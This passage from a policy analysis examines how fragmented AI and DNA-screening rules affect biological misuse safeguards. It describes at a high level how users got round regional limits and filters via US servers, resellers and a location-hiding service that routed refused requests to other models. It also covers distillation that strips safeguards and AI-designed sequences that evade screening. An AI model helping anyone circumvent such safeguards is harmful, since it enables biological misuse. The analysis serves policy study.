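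The EU's capacity to regulate is less certain. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

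That was a quick start, but enforcement may still stall, as it did in data protection. Developers would then have little reason to build to the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2021 report by a campaign group, which found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland's data protection regulator remained unresolved.

European rules are stricter on outside evaluation and on what developers must tell the regulator. When a developer brings in outside biologists to test a model for the AI Office, American users benefit too, because they use the same model. But the EU does not prescribe a biological filter, so developers have no European filter to apply worldwide.

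Bradford's condition about movement holds for customers but not for the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A hospital in Munich will not move to Texas for a chatbot with fewer restrictions, but someone who wants help with a biological weapon can switch to another model in minutes. Bradford's conditions can therefore predict what developers will sell, but not whether those products will prevent misuse.

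### Trading up and racing to the bottom

Before Bradford, the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect" in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set strict limits on car exhaust, carmakers met them because they wanted to sell there, and other governments then tightened their own limits. Siegmann and Anderljung cite later research by Perkins and Neumayer, who found evidence that countries with more multinational companies and more imports are more likely to have strict car emission standards.

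The theory of a race to the bottom predicts the reverse. Companies threaten to leave, a government relaxes its rules to keep jobs and tax revenue, and its neighbours do the same. Companies can enter a similar race if each weakens its safeguards because its competitors have.

Whether companies build to the strictest rule or move to the weakest depends largely on what the rules cover. A limit on exhaust applies to every car sold in California, so a carmaker can't avoid it by moving its factory. But moving would let the carmaker avoid a limit on the factory's own pollution, which applies only where the factory is, and still sell cars in California. The cost of making separate versions also matters, because a carmaker that can cheaply fit a dirtier engine for other states has less reason to sell the clean one everywhere.

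The EU's duties resemble the exhaust limit, because they apply to models offered in Europe wherever the developer trained them. New York likewise requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before offering a frontier model there. Rules on models that a company uses only internally are easier to escape, because a regulator in another country has no sale to act on.

Vogel's account also depends on politics. A company that already meets a strict rule may want its competitors to face the same one. Siegmann and Anderljung think EU-style AI rules would most likely reach US federal law after states adopt them and companies then lobby Congress for a national version. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" is close to that prediction.

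### Which safeguards a developer can vary by place

Siegmann and Anderljung compare making separate versions of a product to a fork in the production process. An early fork, such as training on different data, is expensive because the developer must build and maintain two models. A late fork can be cheap, as when Tesla used a software update in 2019 to reduce Autopilot's functions in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

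Biological safeguards fall at both ends of this process.

| Safeguard | What the developer changes | Cost of a separate version for one place |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving hazardous biology out of the training data | The training data | Very high, because it needs a second training run |
| Capability tests before release | Nothing in the product | No reason to split, because one set of results describes the model everywhere |
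| Refusal training | The model, late in training | Moderate, because the second version needs its own tests |
| Security of model weights | Data centres and staff access | Pointless, because a thief would take the least protected copy |
| Classifiers | Software around the model | Low |
| Identity checks | User accounts | Low for location, high for citizenship |
| Account monitoring | Logs and staff reviews | Low |

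Anthropic already varies its safeguards by user. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls them "two configurations" of the same model, and the company kept the arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026.

When Anthropic launched the first pair in June 2026, Fable 5 passed queries on some risky topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Decoder reported that Anthropic also planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed but its cybersecurity safeguards still on.

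A developer can turn off one category of safeguard for one group of users without training another model. Anthropic does this based on users' credentials, and a developer could use the same method to run strict filters in Paris and weak ones in Houston. There is no public sign that any leading developer varies its filters by location in this way. No law requires a stricter biological filter in Paris, so developers have no legal reason to treat the two cities differently.

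### The June 2026 export directive

A restriction on some users can lead a developer to withdraw a model from everyone. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company had to switch off both models for all customers to comply.

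The directive was about cybersecurity. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but not from the one on Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.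 Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5. Bove (2026) called this a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected that companies could tell customers apart cheaply, perhaps by checking their internet addresses, though they noted that the cost rises with the penalty for mistakes. An internet address gives a rough location but doesn't show citizenship, and the directive took effect at once. Anthropic could not sort its users by citizenship that night, although it could sort them by credentials.

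For almost three weeks, one American order determined whether anyone in the world could use Fable 5. Siegmann and Anderljung had thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they did not expect the United States to pass stricter laws than the EU. They were right about legislation but did not foresee an order addressed to a single company.

The government may not be able to repeat the directive easily. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long held that remote access to software was not an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Limiting a model to vetted partners is less drastic and may last longer. The government also asked OpenAI to do this with GPT-5.6, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. A developer can check a short list of organisations far more easily than the nationality of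 every user.

### How users got round regional limits

Users may get around a developer's regional restrictions. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, but its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes working scientists in such countries who used Claude for biological research that could serve good or harmful ends. They connected through American servers or bought access from resellers.

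One service for life scientists hid its users' locations. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the service, but the operator regained access within days. The operator also added a step that sent requests to other companies' more permissive models if Claude would refuse them.

In another case, the regional limit failed to stop a researcher in an unsupported region from working with Claude for weeks. But filters that applied regardless of location blocked that kind of work on the stronger models, so the researcher used only older and weaker ones. Anthropic judged that these models had given limited help, much of it clerical.

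These are Anthropic's accounts of its own product, and the company chose which cases to publish. They still give developers a reason to use the same biological filters everywhere, even if separate versions would be cheap. A user in a strict country can pretend to be in a lax one, so a weak filter in one country weakens protection in every country where the developer sells.

Filters have limits too. In two other cases the work went ahead largely unblocked, because Anthropic had designed the filter to stop novices from making known weapons, not experts from studying new compounds. The company concluded that it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. Such programmes vary safeguards by person, and a vetted scientist in any country the developer serves could in principle qualify.

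### Who signed the Code

Developers' response to the Code of Practice is one test of whether they build to the strictest rule. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed every chapter, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the other signatories are small companies, and the safety chapter probably does not apply to them because it covers only the most advanced models.

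xAI signed the safety chapter alone, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported in advance. It called the rest of the Code "overreach", according to TechInformed. xAI had the option of refusing everything, so its choice suggests that it found the safety duties easier to accept than those on copyright and transparency.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code, claiming that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Kroet, 2025). No Chinese company was among the early signatories, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the Commission's list.

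Meta must still comply with the AI Act, so declining to sign was not regulatory arbitrage. But Meta does not receive the legal certainty that signatories do, and the AI Office may find it harder to see what the company does about biological risk.

Signing the Code is also weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because a company that already tests for biological risk gives up little by promising to continue. Two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had set out how its existing work matched the Code.

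### Whether safeguards came before the laws

Stronger evidence of building to the strictest rule would be a safeguard that a developer introduced because of a European or state rule and then applied everywhere. The best-documented changes do not fit that description well.

| Date | Developer's step | Legal position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds biological filters and tighter security for model weights with Claude Opus 4 | The EU had passed the AI Act, but its duties for large models had not begun; no state law |
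| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its Frontier Compliance Framework | SB 53 due to take effect in January |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with broader restrictions on biology | EU duties and SB 53 in force |
| June 2026 | Anthropic agrees to security commitments | Export directive in force |
| July 2026 | OpenAI describes how its practices match the Code | EU enforcement powers due in August |

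Anthropic introduced its May 2025 protections under its own voluntary policy, two months before the Commission published the Code and four months before California enacted SB 53. The company knew that European duties were coming and may have been preparing for them, but no law required the protections it chose then, and none requires them now.

Anthropic restricted Fable 5 after two of the laws had taken effect, but it gives a different reason. Tests had clearly shown that its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer be sure of this for the newer models, so it restricted a wider range of questions "out of an abundance of caution".

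The timing suggests that developers strengthen filters when models become more capable and write documents when legal deadlines approach. The security commitments of June 2026 are the clearest case of a developer changing course because of a government. They came after an order about cybersecurity had cut off a product.

This record comes mostly from Anthropic, which publishes more about its biological safeguards than most of its competitors. A company with weaker safeguards might have changed more because of the law, and outsiders would have been less likely to notice. A list of improvements also cannot show whether the laws prevented later cuts to safeguards.

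CSIS likewise attributes the similarity of the rules themselves to "coevolution" between governments and companies. It identifies President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as the earliest major influence. The order's computing threshold became a reference point for both the state bills and the negotiators of the EU Act.

The same people then worked on several sets of rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and soon afterwards chaired the group that drafted the Code's measures on reducing technical risks. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, helped lead the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned. CSIS also cites a 2025 comparison in which Oxford researchers found that companies' own safety policies largely agreed with the Code.

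CSIS's explanation is more convincing than a Brussels effect for the duties that all the rules share, such as publishing a safety framework. Bradford's theory applies only when a rule is stricter than what companies would otherwise do, and the shared duties mostly describe what leading developers were already doing. A Brussels effect remains possible where the Code goes further, especially on outside evaluation. The best evidence would be a developer that started using outside biological evaluators only after signing the Code.

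### Whether competition has loosened voluntary frameworks

Competition has weakened some promises that developers made voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, so that it could adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly.

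In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to hold back more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. The company argued that it made little sense to stop on its own while competitors continued.

Both changes are consistent with a race between companies. Neither shows that a developer weakened its biological filters, though, and Anthropic released Fable 5 with stricter ones four months after it loosened its policy. Competition may weaken promises about whether to build or release a model more than it weakens filters, because a company that pauses loses its position in the market, while a filter only annoys some customers.

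SB 53 does not prevent this kind of loosening, since developers can rewrite their frameworks. A common legal minimum would help more, because each company would know that its competitors had to meet it too. Either a strict national law or matching state laws that cover the same companies could provide one.

### Relocation, thresholds and open weights

No leading developer appears to have moved to escape these laws. OpenAI and Anthropic remain in San Francisco, and moving would gain them little. They would still need to comply with the EU Act to sell in Europe, and they would leave behind many of the specialists they compete to hire.

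Keeping a model below a computing threshold is another possible form of arbitrage. A developer that trains a model with slightly fewer than 10²⁶ operations avoids the three state laws, though not the EU's duties. No public evidence shows that anyone has done this on purpose, and a company at the frontier would usually give up some of the model's abilities for modest savings on compliance.

Models can also fall below a threshold because developers have become more efficient. CSIS discusses DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million to train, although the experiments leading up to it probably cost much more. New York dropped a rule on distilled models that was probably aimed at such cases, but CSIS points out that the rule would have missed small, powerful models made by other methods.

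Distillation can also separate a model's abilities from its safeguards. A developer that trains a model on answers from a well-protected one may reproduce some of its knowledge without its filters or account monitoring. Anthropic's September report mentions one illicit distillation case involving its most capable class of models.

Open-weight releases by companies outside these regimes are the most serious gap, even if the companies never meant to avoid a rule. The EU's duties for the largest models apply to open-weight models offered in Europe, and the Commission can restrict a model that breaks them, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. A Chinese developer with few European customers also has less to lose from a European fine than OpenAI does.

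### Why one weakly guarded model matters

Every clean car sold in a state with strict emissions rules reduces total pollution a little, whatever people drive elsewhere. Safeguards against AI misuse differ because someone seeking help with a biological weapon needs only the most helpful model available.

A simplified example shows what strict safeguards can still achieve. Suppose one could score a model's help with a biological weapon from 0 to 100. All the figures here are invented:

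- A closed model could give 90, but its safeguards reduce this to 10.
- An open-weight model could give 60, and users can remove its safeguards.

A person with access to both models gets 60 points. If a stricter law cut the closed model's figure from 10 to 5, that person would still get 60. If the closed model's developer dropped its safeguards, the person would get 90, so the safeguards reduce the person's figure by 30 points. If the open-weight model improved to 85, they would reduce it by only 5.

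Real users differ more than this. A novice may not know how to run a large open-weight model or may not be able to afford the hardware, and may start with a familiar chatbot whose developer watches for suspicious accounts. Users can also combine models, as the service that Anthropic uncovered did by sending refused requests elsewhere. Strict safeguards still delay misuse while the best-protected models are clearly more capable than the others, and the delay is valuable if governments use it to improve other defences.

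A single US standard would not solve this problem, because it would apply to American developers, most of which already face several sets of rules, while a company such as Z.ai could continue to publish its models from China. Congress could reach more developers by lowering the thresholds or restricting open-weight releases by American companies, but those gains would come from what the law requires, not from having one national standard, and a state could attempt the same within its own jurisdiction. More state laws would do no better against a model people have already downloaded. Stopping someone who uses such a model depends on defences outside it, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

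## DNA synthesis screening under fragmented rules

Turning a biological design on a computer into a working virus requires physical genetic material. Laboratories often order theirs from companies that make DNA to specification, and many of these companies first check the order and the customer, a practice called DNA synthesis screening. Suppliers began screening in the early 2000s, and voluntary codes, federal funding conditions, state laws and foreign guidance have since covered different parts of the market. Screening therefore has a much longer record under fragmented rules than any safeguard on AI models.

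### How a supplier checks an order

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, describes how suppliers screen orders. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, the supplier looks into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

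The customer check matters because a vaccine laboratory may need the same sequence as someone planning an attack. Most large suppliers follow a protocol from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five companies formed in 2009. A human expert reviews each possible match, and the company accepts the order, accepts it subject to more customer checks, or rejects it. Members supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to organisations that demonstrably do legitimate research, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). If doubts remain, US guidance tells the supplier to contact the FBI.

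Expert review is expensive. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen steadily, but reviewers' salaries have not, so screening takes up a growing share of a supplier's costs.

AI design tools can make dangerous DNA orders harder for screening software to detect. Comparing an order with a database works well when a dangerous sequence resembles a known one, but AI can help design less familiar sequences that keep a harmful function. In October 2025, a team that included researchers from Microsoft and two DNA suppliers showed that some screening tools missed such sequences. The team also helped develop a patch, and in a second test the patched tools missed 3% of the malicious sequences.

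Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect standards based on what a tool can detect to last longer than fixed lists of sequences. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, however, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that AI agents may leave many current protocols inadequate without further patches. They add that Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work on screening, would make screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough.

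### Eighteen months without a settled federal rule

A federal advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government tie research funding to the use of suppliers that screen. The government instead issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. It adopted the board's idea only in April 2024, when the White House published its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening under President Biden's executive order on AI. (Nucleic acids are DNA and RNA.) Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy from suppliers that declared they followed the framework.

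Under the framework, suppliers were to look for dangerous stretches of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) from 26 April 2025, and for stretches as short as 50 from 13 October 2026.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which made the framework's status uncertain. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They also had until November 2025 to produce a strategy for extending screening to research without federal funding. They missed both deadlines.

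Experts disagreed about which rules applied in the meantime. Epstein and colleagues write that the order rescinded the framework, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* treats it as in place until officials revised it. The government's notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, announced only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Some researchers thought the 2023 guidance still applied, and others thought the framework had cancelled it. Epstein and colleagues call the result a "de facto lacuna". A university purchasing officer who asked experts in late 2025 whether researchers could use a supplier that did not screen might have received conflicting answers.

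The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. It came 18 months after the order and 15 months after the deadline. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, almost two and a half years after the first version of the funding rule was due to start.

### The November 2026 policy

The new policy is stricter than the one it replaced. Under the 2024 framework, suppliers attested to their own compliance. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and verify the organisations that screen orders, and the health department will keep a public list of certified "Adherent Suppliers". Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy only from suppliers on the list.

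A certified supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a verified screener, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a customer's laboratory. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a new machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

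If the rules are broken, a researcher's institution can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, which prohibits defrauding the government.

But the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports estimates that about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA have federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of US work on human pathogens is done without federal funding. A supplier that wants most of the US market therefore has a strong reason to seek certification, but NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sees little reason for a supplier content with the remaining quarter to pay for it.

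The policy also depends on NIST, which may lack the money to carry out its duties because they are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, says Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress but warned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT told the journal *Science*, the report's source, that institutions' biosafety officers would face a lot of extra work.

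Gillum and Moritz (2025), in *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, warned that new controls on synthetic DNA could overburden institutions with few resources and appear thorough without being so in practice. Both warnings concern a single federal regime. Compliance work can compete with safety work even when only one government sets the rules.

### State laws before and during the gap

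In 2021, Maryland's House Bill 1256 would have required DNA suppliers to obtain state certification or pay up to $1,000 a day. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University testified in favour. The Maryland Tech Council opposed the bill, arguing for federal regulation instead of "a patchwork of state laws and regulations that may differ state by state". The bill's supporters withdrew it that April before a floor vote. More than five years later, Congress has not passed a federal rule.

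California's first step was a 2022 law that required the California State University, and asked the University of California, to write guidance on buying DNA from suppliers that guard against misuse. The University of California's version recommends suppliers that meet the IGSC's criteria or offer equivalent protection, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies*. This guidance did not depend on the federal framework, so it gave California's public universities some direction while the federal position was unclear.

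Governor Newsom signed a much broader law, AB 1864, on 30 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) bars suppliers from making synthetic DNA in California, or selling it to customers there, unless they follow the federal framework and say so on a public website. The law makes the framework's "should" provisions compulsory and applies whether or not the customer has federal funding. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 a day for a violation.

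AB 1864 refers only to the September 2024 revision of the federal framework, so later federal changes don't affect the state law unless the legislature amends it. The White House replaced the framework 36 days after Newsom signed the bill, which leaves California enforcing the superseded version.

The two sets of rules are awkward to follow together but do not conflict. The framework calls for suppliers to keep records for at least three years and the new federal policy for at least eight, so a supplier that keeps them for eight satisfies both. It must still post a declaration for California and obtain federal certification, which duplicates work. California will start requiring suppliers to meet the framework's stricter second stage on 13 October 2027, the same month the federal policy takes full effect.

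Keeping the text fixed protects Californians if a future president weakens the policy. It also leaves the state with a 2024 standard while AI is changing the field quickly, and the legislature would have to pass another bill to update it.

New York also has a screening bill, A3283A, which Assemblyman Alex Bores introduced in January 2025. It had not become law by spring 2026, when Mehta and Hopkins reviewed the field.

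### Congress and other governments

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) in January 2026. It would make every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesisers in the United States screen orders and check customers. The Commerce Department would draw up the list of dangerous sequences. The House has a similar bill, H.R. 10197, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two and pass the result early in 2027.

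Suppliers have asked for such a law. In June 2026 Gammack and others signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, urging Congress to use its current session to make screening compulsory. The Congressional Research Service describes the signatories as life scientists, AI companies, biotechnology developers and other experts, including some IGSC members. They wanted a consistent national standard "rather than a patchwork of conflicting laws" and asked states to build on existing federal and industry guidelines. AB 1864 builds on such a guideline, but that guideline soon went out of date.

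The table compares the main rules and proposals. The European and British entries follow Mehta and Hopkins.

| Rule | Status | Orders covered | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework (2024) | Replaced in November 2026 | Purchases with federal life sciences funding | Condition of funding; suppliers vouched for themselves |
| US national policy (2026) | Full effect in October 2027 | Purchases by recipients of federal life sciences funding | Condition of funding; verified screeners |
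| California AB 1864 | Signed in September 2026 | DNA made in California or sold to customers there | Up to $5,000 a day |
| S. 3741 | Bill in Congress | All sales in the United States | Would be compulsory |
| EU Biotech Act | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
| UK guidance | Published in October 2024 | Suppliers and users in the UK | Voluntary |

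The EU would leave enforcement to its member states, which would audit suppliers according to risk. A New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms. China and India have no national policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the IGSC and say they screen. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers in poorer countries are not required to screen.

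### How many suppliers screen

There seems to be no reliable count of suppliers that screen. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that voluntary compliance with the US guidance was widespread. The IGSC put its share of the global commercial market at about 80% in 2017, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. That is an industry group's estimate of market share, and the other 20% could include many small companies. Mehta and Hopkins write that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened, while smaller ones did so inconsistently.

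In a 2024 study, Kane and Parker interviewed 18 synthetic DNA suppliers, which said they treated every order as potentially dangerous until they had checked it. Their screening methods varied considerably, which Kane and Parker blamed on the lack of standard oversight. Companies willing to discuss their security with researchers may be more careful than the rest.

Edison, Toner and Esvelt placed test orders and reported that 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA that the researchers thought should have raised concern. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the IGSC. The consortium called the study misleading, arguing that the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened them correctly. The test suggests that belonging to a voluntary scheme did not guarantee that a supplier would refuse a difficult order. It does not show how many companies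 screen, since a supplier could check both the order and the customer and still decide to ship.

None of these studies compares screening before and after May 2025. The gap in federal policy caused confusion, but nobody can say whether it reduced the number of orders screened.

### Shopping for a lax supplier

Gammack writes that suppliers who skip screening "may win the order", because screening costs money, delays some deliveries and sometimes means turning a customer away. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) also says that the market favours companies that avoid the cost, and adds that some US suppliers and many foreign ones don't screen.

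Most customers who prefer a faster or cheaper supplier are presumably honest, but their orders keep lax suppliers in business and therefore available to the rare customer who is not. The accounts of this problem rely on reasoning about incentives and on test orders, and none describes a real attacker who moved from a careful supplier to a lax one.

Suppliers have sometimes resisted the pressure without being legally required to. In July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster, cheaper check with no human review. Critics objected that it was weaker than what many firms already did, and the companies had dropped the idea by September. In November both helped found the IGSC, whose protocol required human review. A large company with a reputation to protect may respond to criticism this way, but a small, little-known supplier has less to lose.

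Gammack argues that state rules would be "difficult to administer and easy to route around". He is partly right about AB 1864. A supplier cannot avoid it by moving to Nevada, but it has no effect on a sale between a supplier and a customer who are both outside California. It protects people outside California only if suppliers decide that checking every order is simpler than sorting orders by state.

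The same reasoning applies to national rules. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. They think a US screening requirement for everyone who sells to those customers could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, since foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep their American business. That would be a large effect for one country's law, but about half the market would still depend on other governments' rules.

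By 2030, Sentinel wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a given sequence, a randomly chosen supplier would have a 72% chance of catching it. Someone who tried several suppliers would then run a serious risk of discovery, provided that suppliers reported what they caught and someone compared the reports.

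A state attorney general who saw only California's orders would be much less likely than a central authority to notice one person placing suspicious orders in several states. In 2004, the geneticist George Church proposed a clearing house that would look for related orders at other suppliers and alert the police to suspicious ones. Under the new policy, verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

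### Depending on one federal rule

The history of DNA synthesis screening supports a national law to cover suppliers that fall outside any rule, but it gives less support to relying on a single federal rule. The 2024 framework was an executive policy, so a new administration could put it in doubt without Congress. NTI points out that the same is true of the 2026 policy. S. 3741 would be harder to undo because Congress would have to repeal it, but it could still become much less effective if nobody funds NIST to test the screeners.

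State law was little help during the gap. The 2022 California law covered only public universities, and Newsom signed AB 1864 when the gap was nearly over. State law may help more if a future president withdraws the federal policy, because suppliers would still have to screen orders from California, including orders from private companies that the federal policy does not cover. A national statute that allowed stricter state laws could provide broad coverage while keeping state laws as a backup. The dispute over preemption of state AI laws is also about whether federal law should allow stricter state rules.

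The delay produced a stricter policy, but officials could have written it while keeping the old framework clearly in force. A clause that ended the old framework only when the new one was ready would have prevented most of the confusion.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

The DNA market has many suppliers, some of which are under no binding rule, whereas frontier AI has a few large developers, most of which already answer to several governments. Shopping for a lax DNA supplier is therefore evidence about gaps in coverage, but little evidence about whether a second or third set of rules on the same AI company weakens its safeguards. The closest parallel in AI is someone who turns to a developer outside all the regimes.

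Rules that depend on a customer's location should work better for DNA than for chatbots, because DNA has to be delivered to an address. A state can regulate what companies deliver to its residents, whereas chatbot users can hide where they are. A DNA supplier can also hold an order while an expert reviews it, but a chatbot answers in seconds.

DNA suppliers also get a new chance to refuse with each order. A benchtop synthesiser is the closest equivalent to an open-weight model, because the customer uses it out of the supplier's sight. But the government can require new machines to check each job with a screener before running it, a control that published model weights lack.

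Governments can tell DNA suppliers which orders to check, and NIST can test whether a screener catches known dangerous sequences, but the state AI laws prescribe no biological safeguards. A single DNA standard could therefore set a minimum level of protection, while a single AI standard modelled on today's state laws would mostly set minimum documentation requirements.

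## What federal preemption would do to biological safeguards

A federal AI law could set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which forbids them to. A ceiling could end the framework, audit and reporting duties that California, New York and Illinois have enacted, so its effect on biological safeguards depends on what Congress requires instead. Congress has passed neither, though members have written several competing bills since President Trump issued an executive order on the issue.

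### The order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order gives three objections to state AI laws: that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups; that some laws, such as Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, push developers to build ideological bias into their models; and that others regulate beyond the state's borders and interfere with interstate commerce.

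The order gave several officials work to do:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. It can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, it had to identify laws that make models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in breach of the Constitution.
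- Commerce also had to bar states with listed laws from part of the money left in a federal broadband programme. Other agencies had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no such law or agreed not to enforce it.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a proposal for Congress to preempt state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy.

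The order does not mention biological weapons or catastrophic risk, and it does not direct officials to consider how a state law affects safety. Its test for unconstitutional disclosure requirements could cover laws such as SB 53, which work mainly by making developers publish information. The order exempts child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI from its proposal to Congress, and leaves room to exempt other topics, but these exemptions do not limit the task force or the Commerce list.

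An executive order cannot cancel a state law. State law gives way to the US Constitution, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them. A president's instructions to officials are none of these, so the order relies on lawsuits, grant conditions and a request to Congress.

Those tools could still weaken state safeguards. A state that needed the grant money might promise not to enforce its AI law, and developers could then ignore the law even though it was still on the books. But the order did not stop the main laws on catastrophic risk. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires yearly audits, the following July.

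### What the White House asked for

The White House's *National Policy Framework* (March 2026) recommends to Congress that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. Such a law would probably end most of what the three state laws require on biological risk, since their frameworks cover how a developer tests a model and decides whether it is safe to release.

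The White House also wants to stop states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Someone who uses a chatbot to make a pathogen is such a third party, so the clause could protect a developer from state penalties after a biological attack, even if the developer had switched off the chatbot's filters. The failed Illinois liability bill offered similar protection, but only to developers that published and followed a safety protocol.

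States would keep their general laws, including those on fraud and consumer protection. If a developer advertised biological filters that did not work, a user exploited the weakness, and the state sued the developer, a court would have to decide whether the state was enforcing its consumer law or punishing the developer for the user's crime.

Little federal regulation would replace the preempted state laws. The White House asks Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI. It does want national security agencies to have enough technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for any risks, partly by consulting developers. That could improve federal biological testing, but the recommendations would not require any developer to take part.

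### The June draft

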